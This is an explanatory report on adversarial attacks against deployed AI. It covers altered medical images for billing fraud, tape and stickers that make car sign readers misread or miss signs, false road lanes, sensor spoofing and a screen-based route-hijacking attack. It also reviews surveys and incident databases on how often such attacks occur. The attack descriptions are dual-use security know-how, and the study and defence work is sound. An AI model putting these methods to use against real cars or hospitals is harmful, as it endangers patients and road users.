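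Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a neural network classifies a photograph of it as cancer. A dishonest dermatologist might first send photographs of other patients' cancers. If the insurer learned to catch that, the dermatologist could send photographs of the actual patients' harmless moles, with invisible changes made so that the network would classify them as cancer.

In the 2018 experiment, the skin network was wrong on 12.4% of unaltered pictures and 62.1% of those altered using a substitute network. If both rates held for harmless moles, a dermatologist who submitted pictures of 1,000 of them would get paid for roughly 124 without altering the pictures and 621 with the attack.

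Some methods would be hard to prove as fraud. Researchers have fooled image networks just by rotating a picture to a particular angle, and a dermatologist could do the same by choosing how to hold the camera. Insurers could alter pictures of mild disease so that the software found nothing they had to pay for. If a regulator let software measure whether tumours had shrunk, a drug company could alter scans taken after treatment to make its drug look more effective.

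Mirsky and colleagues add motives that do not depend on an insurer's software. A patient could fake an injury to claim insurance, or someone could add a tumour to a politician's scan, hoping the politician would resign.

### Why not use ransomware?

Altering scans seems like unnecessary work for criminals who want money from a hospital. An intruder who controls the hospital's archive could lock the files and demand payment, as criminals already do, without knowing anything about neural networks. Zhang and colleagues write that cyberattacks on health care, including ransomware, grew between 2010 and 2024 and now compromise millions of patient records each year.

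Mirsky and colleagues suggest that a gang could alter a few of a hospital's scans and demand payment to reveal which ones. But the hospital would have to trust the gang's list, and gangs can already put heavy pressure on hospitals to pay by locking their files.

The objection is weaker when the attacker wants to deceive people about one patient. A criminal could edit the written report instead, but another doctor who checked the scan would find the mistake. An altered scan could deceive that doctor too.

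Insiders have the least trouble getting access. A dermatologist who takes the pictures doesn't need to steal a password, and a technician who contributes training images does so as part of the job. But insiders also have easier ways to commit fraud. A dishonest doctor can bill for an operation that never took place or exaggerate how long a real one lasted.

Altering pictures for billing fraud is worthwhile only when an insurer lets software decide on payment and also checks for swapped pictures. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that many insurers were beginning to ask for images and text as proof, but their mole-classifier example was hypothetical. The financial motive is well established, but the opportunity depends on how insurers use AI.

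### Has it happened outside research?

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. Their article did not describe a systematic search for cases, and it is now seven years old.

A later case would most likely come to light in court papers, insurers' audits, incident databases or safety notices, but investigators could still mistake an attack for an accident. For example, a manufacturer that recalls a device over wrong readings might record a software fault without learning that someone had altered the images.

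The victims may not notice the tampering either. Doctors and software also miss tumours by accident, so a patient with a missed tumour has no reason to suspect it. If the archive holds only the altered scan, the hospital has no original to compare it with. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with scans, just as it is weak evidence that nobody has avoided recognition by a police camera.

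## Do attacks on driving systems work on cars that are sold?

Some attacks work on cars that are sold. Researchers have made these cars miss a stop sign, read a speed limit of 35 miles an hour as 85, and follow a false lane towards oncoming traffic. But an attack that works on one car often fails on another. When a team tried published attacks on four recent models, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect, perhaps partly because most of the cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it. These tests involved driver assistance, not commercial driverless taxis.

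### Stickers on a stop sign

In the best-known experiment, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a network read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit, but they did not test a car's own software. They designed the stickers to look like graffiti, which people expect to see on signs and tend to ignore.

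A car approaching a sign films it from changing distances and angles, so a pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next. Eykholt and colleagues therefore looked for a single pattern that worked across many photographs of the sign, taken in different conditions. The pattern also had to use colours that a printer could reproduce and a camera could pick up.

The stickers fooled the network in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. Stickers also fooled another network, trained mainly on German signs, in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

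The sticker attacks by Eykholt and colleagues were white-box attacks on two networks they had built themselves. The moving car only carried the camera, and the network did not control the car's brakes or steering. MIT Technology Review later wrote that such stickers had tricked "a self-driving car", which overstates the result.

### Finding a sign before reading it

Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers, which identify a sign in a picture already cropped to it. A car needs a detector, which also has to find the sign in a whole street scene and draw a box around it.

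Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' videos (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. One likely reason is that a detector seldom draws its box exactly around a sign, so the pattern keeps shifting inside the box. The classifiers also worked from pictures only 32 pixels across, which give the attacker fewer pixels to change.

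The stickers had been calculated for other networks, however, so Lu and colleagues had tested a transfer attack. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune. Before the end of 2017, three of the same researchers reported patterns that fooled detectors, and Eykholt and colleagues extended their method to YOLO.

### Altered speed limits on a test track

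In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested altered speed limit signs on the built-in sign reader of a car they do not name. They worked for Harman, which supplies electronics to carmakers.

The team could not inspect the car's software, so they used their own networks to generate about 1,500 altered signs. They showed these on a television, filmed them from many angles and gave the pictures to a different network. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the usable views. The researchers chose a smaller set of these by hand and printed them at full size.

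They then drove the car around a track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the sign reader, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The team had already discarded most of the signs it calculated, so the 40% applies only to the signs that remained. But an attacker could select signs in the same way and would need only one that worked.

The 40% also depends on how the researchers defined success. They counted a sign as successful if the car reported the wrong limit they had chosen, or if the sign reader unexpectedly froze for about a minute. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored the sign, although a driver relying on the display could then miss a change in the limit.

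### A strip of tape on a 35 sign

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the computer security company McAfee, describes a test in which an altered sign changed a car's speed. ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems. McAfee used two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras.

The researchers began with four stickers calculated to fool a network connected to a webcam. The stickers also fooled the Tesla's camera, so the team tried fewer. In the end they needed only a strip of black tape about two inches long, which extended the middle bar of the 3 and made the car read the 35 as 85.

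The cruise control could take its speed from the sign reader, and the car began to accelerate. It apparently did so only when the driver switched on the cruise control by double-tapping its lever. The researcher at the wheel braked well before the car reached 85 miles an hour. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car needs about six times as much distance to brake from 85 as from 35.

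The tape suggests that an attacker may not need a calculated pattern. McAfee used calculation to find the weakness, but someone could discover by trial and error that the camera misreads a 3 with a longer middle bar as an 8. A vandal could also copy the tape without knowing anything about neural networks.

According to McAfee, more than 40 million vehicles used Mobileye cameras, but the researchers tested the tape on one older version of the camera in two models from one carmaker, so that figure is not the number of vehicles at risk. A newer version, in a 2020 vehicle, read the sign correctly, although the researchers tested it only briefly. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye told them of any plan to fix the older version.

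Fortune (2020) reported that McAfee did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) quoted the company reply that autonomous vehicles would also use other data, such as maps built from many drivers' journeys. A map that recorded the limit as 35 could expose the error, but it would help less at roadworks, where a temporary sign may set a different limit.

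### A false lane

In 2019 Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, reported attacks on Tesla's Autopilot. According to Morgulis and colleagues, stickers on the road could make the software detect a lane that wasn't there, and heavy blurring of a real lane could stop the software from detecting it. The lab also turned on the car's automatic windscreen wipers by showing its camera a screen with a calculated pattern.

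The false lane could be more dangerous than a wrong speed limit, because Autopilot steers by the lanes it detects. Schneier wrote in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot* that the stickers could make the car drive into oncoming traffic. Morgulis and colleagues wrote in the same year that nobody had yet demonstrated this in real driving. Researchers have since demonstrated it at a crossroads, where a false lane led a Tesla in its automatic steering mode into the oncoming lane.

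Tesla called the attack unrealistic, MIT Technology Review reports. A driver watching the road could take the wheel, but might have little time. The attacker also has to prepare the road without anyone noticing. Tencent's team had full control of the Autopilot computer in their own car while they studied it, and an attacker would probably need similar access to a car with the same software.

The lab had also found a way to take over the steering remotely by ordinary hacking, and Tesla said a software update had fixed the flaw. A network's tendency to misread some road markings is harder to fix than a specific hole in a program, because engineers may have to retrain the network and then check that it still finds real lanes.

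### Four cars on a car park roof

Each of these tests involved one car or one kind of camera, so they did not show how widely such attacks would work. To find out, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024. They had already found sign recognition in 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. They do not identify the four models, but say they come from a list of five: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson.

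One car could recognize only stop signs, two could recognize only speed limit signs, and one could recognize both, which made five functions to test. The team chose three published attacks that make a detector miss a sign. They prepared each attack on two research detectors, then used the resulting versions on the cars as transfer attacks. This gave 30 combinations of function, attack and detector, and the team tested each one three times.

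They did this on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 miles an hour. They counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Average transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that hid the sign from a car |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, a later version of Eykholt and colleagues' method | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
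| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 |

The two successful combinations each worked in all three runs, for six successes in 90 runs, or 6.67%. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that could read both kinds of sign. That car still read altered speed limits correctly.

An attack's success on research models was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on a product. FTE had the best record on research models but never worked on the cars tested, even though its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car. RP2 hid a stop sign from one car every time, despite having the worst record. The average success rate of 6.67% understates the risk to that car's owners, because an attacker who knew which pattern worked would use it every time.

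The attacks are unlikely to have failed because they were poorly reproduced. None of the three had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from their inventors. On research models, the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals or better.

Three runs are too few to measure the success rate of any single combination. An attack that works 30% of the time still has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing three times in a row. But 84 failures across 28 combinations are good evidence that most of these attacks rarely work on these cars in those conditions.

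Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too high because it includes all sales of the five listed brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four. If Toyota was the brand they left out, the results would apply to only about 19% of the systems sold, and even that would require every model of a brand to use the same system.

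### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars stored a stop sign and its location in memory until they had passed it, so they could still respond to the sign if a lorry blocked it from view.

To test this, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and took the sign away. They waited up to a minute, then drove past where the sign had been. In every run, the three cars behaved as if it were still there. Ordinary tracking software usually drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it.

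This memory makes a real sign much harder to hide. One detection is enough, so the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. The memory also helps an attacker who uses a false sign, because the attacker has to fool the car only once.

A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the car has n separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack works at each one with probability p, independently of the others. Then

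- chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ
- chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a probability p of 0.9 of working at each moment, and an approach has n = 20 moments, the attacker hides a real sign in about 12% of approaches and makes a false one appear in almost 100%. A false sign that works at only 5% of moments would still appear in about 64% of approaches.

In practice, a car's chances to detect a sign are not independent, so hiding a sign is easier than pⁿ suggests, and making one appear is harder than it would be if they were independent. The number of chances also depends on speed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles an hour, but four or five seconds at 25. If the car had one chance a second and p was still 0.9, the attack would hide the sign in about 10% of approaches at 5 miles an hour and 66% at 25. The slow driving on the roof may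 therefore have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

### Measuring an attack on the whole approach

Earlier papers usually reported the average share of frames in which an attack worked. That average can mislead when the car remembers signs it has already detected. Suppose an attack always hides a sign during the second half of an approach but never during the first. Its average is 50%, but it always fails because the car detects the sign in the first half.

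Wang and colleagues propose a measure that takes this into account. They divide the approach into n stretches of road and measure fᵢ, the share of frames in which the attack works in stretch i. The estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is

(f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(d / (n·v·t))

where d is the distance at which the detector normally finds the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to memorise a sign. The exponent adjusts for how many chances to memorise the sign fit into each stretch. For a false sign, they replace each fᵢ with 1 − fᵢ and subtract the result from 1.

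RP2 illustrates the effect. It hid a stop sign from a research detector, whose weights the attacker knew, in almost every frame at 20 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Under the formula, RP2 has about a 2% chance of hiding the sign throughout at 30 miles an hour with a memorising time of half a second. The published figures below are averages over speeds of 25 to 35 miles an hour and memorising times of up to one second.

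| Attempt to hide a stop sign from research detectors | Average share of frames | Estimated chance over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, weights known | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, weights known | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, weights known | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, as transfer attacks | 39.1% | 12.6% |

The transfer result of 12.6% is much closer to the 6.67% on real cars than the original papers' 51.6% is. Memory could therefore account for much of the gap, but not for every result. One car had no memory for stop signs and still displayed them in every attack. The car that missed them had a memory, but evidently never detected the sign well enough to use it.

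The estimates suggest that false signs are the easier attack. SIB's version had an estimated 87.6% chance of success when the attacker knew the weights, and 64.2% as a transfer attack. The team did not try false signs on the four cars, but *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) reports that a commercial Mobileye device notified its user of a traffic sign that a drone had projected. That result is consistent with the estimates, although it comes from a single product.

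The effect of changing one sign into another, as McAfee did, is harder to predict. An attack on a speed limit sign has to work just before the car passes the sign if later readings replace earlier ones, but from a distance if the car keeps its first reading.

### False signals and combined sensors

An attacker can also send false signals directly to a sensor. Petit and colleagues showed that infrared light could make a lidar record false readings, and that a laser could permanently damage a camera. Yan and colleagues interfered with the sensors of a Tesla Model S and made it misjudge its distance from nearby obstacles. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* describes both studies in its related work.

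False signals have worked on some lidars, but a survey of sensor attacks by Zhang and colleagues lists several limits. An attacker can create only a limited number of false points, within a narrow range of angles, and newer lidars have protections that make this harder. The attacker also has to keep the transmitting equipment aimed at a moving car, whereas a sticker stays in place.

Carmakers can combine sensors so that one checks another, but the protection depends on what the software does when they disagree. Suppose an attacker can fool a camera half the time and a lidar one time in five, independently, whether by creating a false object or by hiding a real one. If the software accepts an object only when both sensors detect it, the attacker can create a false object 10% of the time and hide a real one 60% of the time. If detection by either sensor is enough, those rates are reversed.

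| Rule for accepting an object | False object accepted | Real object missed |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must detect it | 10% | 60% |
| Either sensor is enough | 60% | 10% |

The strict rule makes it easier to hide a pedestrian, but the looser rule causes more false alarms, and braking hard for one in fast traffic can also be dangerous. Real systems use more complicated rules and may give one sensor more weight than another. If the software relies mostly on the camera, for example, an attacker gains little by fooling the lidar.

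A second sensor also has to measure what the attacker has changed. Lidar could confirm that a road sign is there, but it would not normally reveal that tape has turned a 35 into an 85. A map is the useful check for that. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition combined the camera with another source. Their test signs stood on a car park roof, where no map would have recorded them, so the test does not measure how much a map would help on a public road.

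### Leading a car off its route

Most of these attacks are meant to cause a single mistake. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to lead a self-driving car to a destination the attacker chooses, with the car still obeying traffic rules. A vehicle with a screen on its back drives ahead of the self-driving car. The screen shows patterns calculated to influence the car's steering, and the attacker changes them according to how the car responds.

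The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 pairs of original and false routes (87%) in a driving simulator. The researchers used two end-to-end driving models. They also tested the attack on a DonkeyCar, a small model car, but not on any car that is sold.

The attack adapts to the victim's behaviour, unlike the printed signs in earlier tests. But the attacker has to stay directly in front for the whole journey, and another car pulling in between could end the attack. A passenger might also notice on a phone that the route is wrong. In one version, Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker who knows a car's make and model can obtain the weights of its driving model or a similar one. That may be optimistic, since Wang and colleagues say there is no effective general way to reverse-engineer commercial sign-recognition systems.

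SimLingo, one of the two driving models, processes language as well as images. Written instructions like those that misled the medical models might therefore mislead it too, for instance if they appeared on a roadside poster. Sun and colleagues used calculated patterns rather than written commands, so their result doesn't show that this would work.

### Has anyone attacked a car's perception maliciously?

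Researchers ran all the experiments above on test tracks, in empty car parks, in simulators or with their own vehicles. The experiments show that attacks are possible, but not how often anyone has tried one on a stranger's car. In 2020 McAfee thought an attacker could cause harm with an altered sign, but called its own work "highly academic".

People have deliberately stopped driverless taxis by much simpler means. In July 2023, protesters in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo cars, which kept them from moving. The protesters relied on the cars stopping for a real obstacle, so they did not need to make a network misread anything. The stopped cars blocked the street but did not crash.

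Someone who wants to cause a crash also has simpler options, such as removing a stop sign, which would endanger human drivers too. An altered sign makes more sense for an attacker who wants to affect only cars with a certain system, or who wants the crash to look like the car's fault.

Investigators could miss such an attack. A strip of tape stays on the sign, but investigators would look for the tape only if they suspected the sign. A projected sign or a false lidar signal disappears when the attacker switches off the equipment, so unless the car saved its sensor data, the crash could look like an ordinary software error.

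## How often are deployed systems attacked, according to the people who run them?

Nobody has a reliable figure. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues questioned 139 people who work with AI, and 24 said somebody had got around one of their AI systems. Only five of the 24 described an attack on a model, and two of those five doubted it was deliberate. Public databases list more than a thousand AI incidents, but few are attacks on models. The numbers could be low because criminals prefer easier methods or because most victims never notice the attacks.

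### What companies feared in 2020

Practitioner surveys use interviews or questionnaires to question people who build or run machine-learning systems. In an early example, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Eighteen organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and none were start-ups. Ten were cybersecurity firms, the largest group, and five were healthcare organisations, the next largest. Most of the 28 were in the United States or Europe.

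The interviewers listed attacks and asked each organisation which one would affect it most. Poisoning got ten votes, model stealing six and adversarial examples two. Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as stickers on a road sign. The votes add up to 29, which is more than the number of organisations, although each could choose only one attack, so at least one count must be slightly wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical attacks got no votes because the organisations had no cars or drones. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to the risks carmakers face.

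Their findings include no count of actual attacks, but they show that the organisations were poorly prepared to notice one. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on models. One security analyst worried most about phishing emails and malware, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular libraries for building neural networks already protected against them.

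### Practitioners who had not heard of the attacks

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey that found fairly low awareness of security and privacy among practitioners. Those who had worked with machine learning for longer tended to know more, but those with more academic education did not. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025), almost two-thirds of the respondents rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the attacks the survey named, which included evasion and poisoning.

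Later papers give different numbers of participants, 83 in Grosse and colleagues and 72 in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. The 24% would be about 20 people in the first case and 17 in the second, so the conclusion is the same. Someone who has never heard of evasion is unlikely to report it and may blame a strange result on a bug.

*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) interviewed 15 practitioners and, according to Grosse and colleagues, found evidence of rudimentary attacks on AI in use. But the interviewees often mixed up attacks on models with ordinary hacking, so if a survey only asks whether someone has attacked a company's AI, a "yes" could mean either. Interviewers can clear up some of this confusion by asking what a person means. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* covers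 only 12 professionals, too few to estimate a rate.

### Twenty-four reports, five of them about models

Grosse and colleagues describe their 2022 survey as the first published estimate of machine-learning security incidents that the media had not covered. They used an anonymous 32-question questionnaire and did not pay respondents. They first approached their own contacts, advertised on social media, and then sent direct messages to members of online groups for machine-learning practitioners. The most common industry among respondents was healthcare, with 18 people (12.9%), followed by IT security, with 15 (10.8%).

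Grosse and colleagues asked respondents whether they had ever encountered a "circumvention" of their AI-based systems or workflows. Of the sample, 24 people (17.3%) said yes, and eight of them had seen more than four circumventions. The researchers then asked the 24 to describe what had happened.

| What the respondent described | People | Share of all 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 | 2.2% |
| Poisoning | 2 | 1.4% |
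| A data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| Other ordinary hacking, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 | 2.9% |
| Nothing that identified the incident | 9 | 6.5% |

One of the three evasion reports was about job seekers who sent spam to improve their chances with recruitment software. The other two were about image recognition errors that made autonomous vehicles plan dangerous paths, and both may have been accidents. One poisoning report was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees, who feared that automation would replace them, stalled or sabotaged their work labelling training data. None of the five reports mentioned a calculated change to an image.

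If only the three reports without such doubts were real attacks on models, 2.2% of respondents had seen one. If all five were real, along with the nine that nobody could identify, the share would be 10.1%. Even the higher figure may leave out some attacks. One respondent, answering a different question, described users who tested comments to learn what would trigger a company's spam and abuse filters, then shared what they had learned. This is evasion by trial and error, but it isn't counted among the five reports.

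The survey included eighteen healthcare workers, too few to estimate how often anyone attacks medical AI, and some of them may not have worked with images.

### How far to trust the 17.3%

If the 139 people had been a random sample of practitioners, a standard formula would give the uncertainty due to chance. With p as the share who said yes and n as the number of people, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.173 ± 0.063

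or about 11% to 24%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share in about 95% of random samples. But when Grosse and colleagues sorted the descriptions, the share fell from 17.3% to 3.6%, far below the bottom of the interval. What respondents meant by a circumvention therefore mattered more than the size of the sample.

The sample was also made up of volunteers, and people who have seen an attack may be keener to answer questions about attacks. Suppose that 5% of all practitioners have seen a circumvention, and that they are four times as likely as others to fill in the questionnaire. The share among respondents would then be

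(0.05 × 4) / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95) = 17.4%

which is almost exactly what the survey found. Grosse and colleagues have some evidence of this problem. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little, had not come across the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field. One of the online groups the researchers recruited from was for users of a toolbox for testing models against attacks.

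Other problems make the figure too low. Up to 35 respondents were academics with no industry experience, who had less chance to see an attack on a product. If all 35 are excluded and none of them reported a circumvention, the share among the remaining 104 people would be 23%. Some victims would not have noticed the attack, and others may have kept quiet, even on an anonymous form, because their employer forbids them to discuss incidents. One person refused to take part because of confidentiality. If half the victims noticed, and four in five of those said so, 17.3% would mean that about 43% had been affected (0.173 / (0.5 × 0.8)).

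The same survey result could therefore come from a true share of 5% or 43%, depending on which assumptions are right. Surveying ten times as many volunteers would shrink the interval to about a third of its width, but would not correct any of these errors.

Even if every respondent answered this question accurately, the answers would not show what share of inputs are attacks, which determines how many of a product's errors come from attackers. Two colleagues could report the same incident. The question also covered a respondent's whole experience, so someone who saw one attack six years ago counts the same as someone who saw one last week.

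### Do outsiders have the access that attacks need?

In the 2022 survey, people who considered an attack irrelevant often said that outsiders could not reach their training data or their model's inputs. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could reach (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). About half of them had models in production, 15.5% worked in healthcare and 9.2% worked for carmakers or their suppliers. The table gives shares of the whole sample, and the rows don't add up to 100%, partly because some people skipped questions.

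| Part of the system | Outsiders have access | Outsiders have no access |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Inputs to the finished model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

Only 4.1% of respondents allowed access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. Another 34.6% allowed enough access for a black-box attack. Researchers who attack their own copy of a model therefore assume access that is rare in practice, unless the attacker can steal the model or build a good substitute.

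Many black-box attacks require hundreds of queries to the model. In the 2023 survey, 36.5% of respondents allowed no queries, about 15% allowed fewer than 100 and about 15% set no limit. Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with 11 published attacks, eight of which needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents had a limit in that range. The researchers conclude that many papers assume an unrealistic number of queries.

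That comparison understates how practical the attacks are. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 50,000 or has no limit, and at least 24% of survey respondents allowed 1,000 or more. But a strict limit can stop some attacks. The one-pixel attack described earlier starts with 400 candidate changes, so a limit of 100 queries would stop it in its first round.

Published poisoning attacks also often assume too much access to the training data. In 13 of the 16 papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacker changed between 10% and 30% of it. Few practitioners would let an outsider do that directly. But a company that restricts access to its training data can still have taken pictures from the internet, and an attacker could tamper with those before the company collects them. Of the respondents who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used nothing from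 public sources, while 10% got more than three-quarters of their data from public sources.

Nearly half of all respondents (48.1%) also took a model from somebody else and trained it further. An attacker could plant a backdoor in the original model without touching the company's own data.

These answers cover only the access that practitioners knew about. Mirsky and colleagues read a hospital's scans by attaching a device to a cable, which the hospital would be unlikely to list as public access. A carmaker might say that outsiders cannot send inputs to its model, although anyone can put a sign in front of the car's camera. The survey is good evidence about which attacks are possible through ordinary channels, but not about how many people have tried them.

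### What incident databases count

Incident databases do not depend on who answers a questionnaire, but most of their entries come from news reports. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) compared several collections in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* and have since updated the paper with figures from July 2026.

| Collection | Entries | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 16,600 | AI harms of many kinds, from news and research |
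| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | AI harms of many kinds, from news and research |
| AVID | Over 1,500 | Weaknesses and failures, including ethical ones |
| *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024) | 32 | Incidents from anonymous reports |
| MITRE case studies | 31 | Attacks, including researchers' own tests |

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. An incident doesn't have to involve an attacker, so the database includes a pedestrian's death in a self-driving car accident and a wrongful arrest after a false face match. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites 5,499 reports in March 2026 but only 1,366 separate incidents, because several news outlets often cover the same one.

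Attacks on models are hard to pick out in the database. It has categories for the type of harm and the attacker's intent, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors filled them in inconsistently and left most of them empty. A search for entries marked as deliberate would therefore miss many that nobody had classified.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, took the 1,130 incidents recorded in the database up to December 2024 and kept about 320 that involved 47 companies selling AI products. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these, and misinformation 15%. Security attacks and a lack of capability or robustness together made up 29%, but a model can lack robustness without anyone attacking it. The categories that cover model theft and adversarial examples made up less than 10%, or fewer than 32 incidents.

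That is an upper limit on two kinds of attack in one part of the database, and it excludes poisoning. The companies were mostly technology suppliers, such as OpenAI and Google, so their incidents may differ from those at hospitals or police forces. Piao and colleagues also warn that the database favours newsworthy events. It is therefore more likely to include a chatbot that spreads a false story than a security flaw that a company repairs quietly.

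*When Your AI Becomes a Target* is a 2024 study by Grosse and colleagues for a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Bieringer and colleagues list 32 incidents from it and give anonymous reports as the source. They cite the study as evidence that attacks affect real systems, including cases in which people reverse-engineered existing models. Victims may report anonymously what they would not tell a journalist, but outsiders cannot check those reports. Nor can anyone calculate a rate of attack from the 32 incidents, because nobody knows how many systems they came from.

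Other counts combine real crimes with tests. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study of 89 "real-world" attack scenarios from MITRE's collection and the AI Incident Database, in which convolutional networks were among the most frequent targets. But MITRE's cases include exercises that had no victim, such as iProov's test with live face swaps.

Better forms for reporting incidents could help. Bieringer and colleagues propose counting an event as an AI security incident only if it affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and causes harm, and they want reports to record the attacker's intent. In a trial, three of the researchers used their form to classify five incidents. The overlap between their answers averaged 0.71, where 1 would mean they chose the same labels. They disagreed most about the type of harm. Different people can therefore classify incidents fairly consistently,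 although the trial covered only five incidents and the three had helped design the form.

### Why criminals might choose cheaper methods

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry argued that research on attacks had diverged from what criminals do. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's team could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack.

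The argument is particularly strong for software that detects intruders in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an outsider normally has no access to such a model's weights and cannot query it freely. Changing one feature of the traffic may also force changes in others, whereas an attacker can alter each pixel of a picture separately. An intruder can easily make simple changes without knowing anything about the model, and so has little reason to start with anything harder.

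Appel reports that Apruzzese and colleagues consider economics the main driver of computer security. If an attack works with probability p, brings in G when it works and costs c, its expected profit is

p·G − c

Suppose a thief could take $5,000 from an account. A fake video costs $100 and works one time in five, while a calculated pattern costs $3,000 of skilled work and works two times in five. On average, the thief would make $900 per attempt with the video and lose $1,000 with the pattern. The pattern would be the better choice only if the thief could take more than $14,500.

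The pattern becomes more profitable than the fake video if the thief can reuse it. Over ten accounts, its cost falls to $300 per attempt and its expected profit rises to $1,700, well above that of the fake video. Published software could lower the cost further, because only the first attacker would need the skill. Krawczyk and colleagues write that readily available AI tools may already let people without technical training carry out complex attacks. The economic argument therefore explains why calculated attacks seem rare now, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to stay rare.

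The known cases support the argument so far. The phishing pages and face-check frauds described earlier used simpler methods than gradient-based attacks, and the labellers in the 2022 survey sabotaged training data simply by labelling it badly. The absence of gradient-based attacks from known crimes therefore does not show that the systems are safe.

### Would anyone notice an attack?

Attacks may also seem rare because organisations fail to detect them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists manipulated inputs and attacks on a model's integrity among the incidents that organisations have no clear way to detect or trace to whoever caused them. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 that most security engineers they interviewed could not detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems.

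In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The average answer was 50, with about a quarter of answers below 25 and a quarter above 75. The researchers decided that the answers contained too little information to use. Many respondents may have had no idea how likely they were to notice an attack.

In the 2022 survey, people who had seen more circumventions tended to work in organisations with more protective measures, such as plans for responding to incidents. An organisation may add protection after an attack, but a team that investigates incidents will also discover more of them. The survey data can't separate these explanations, because respondents reported circumventions and protective measures at the same time.

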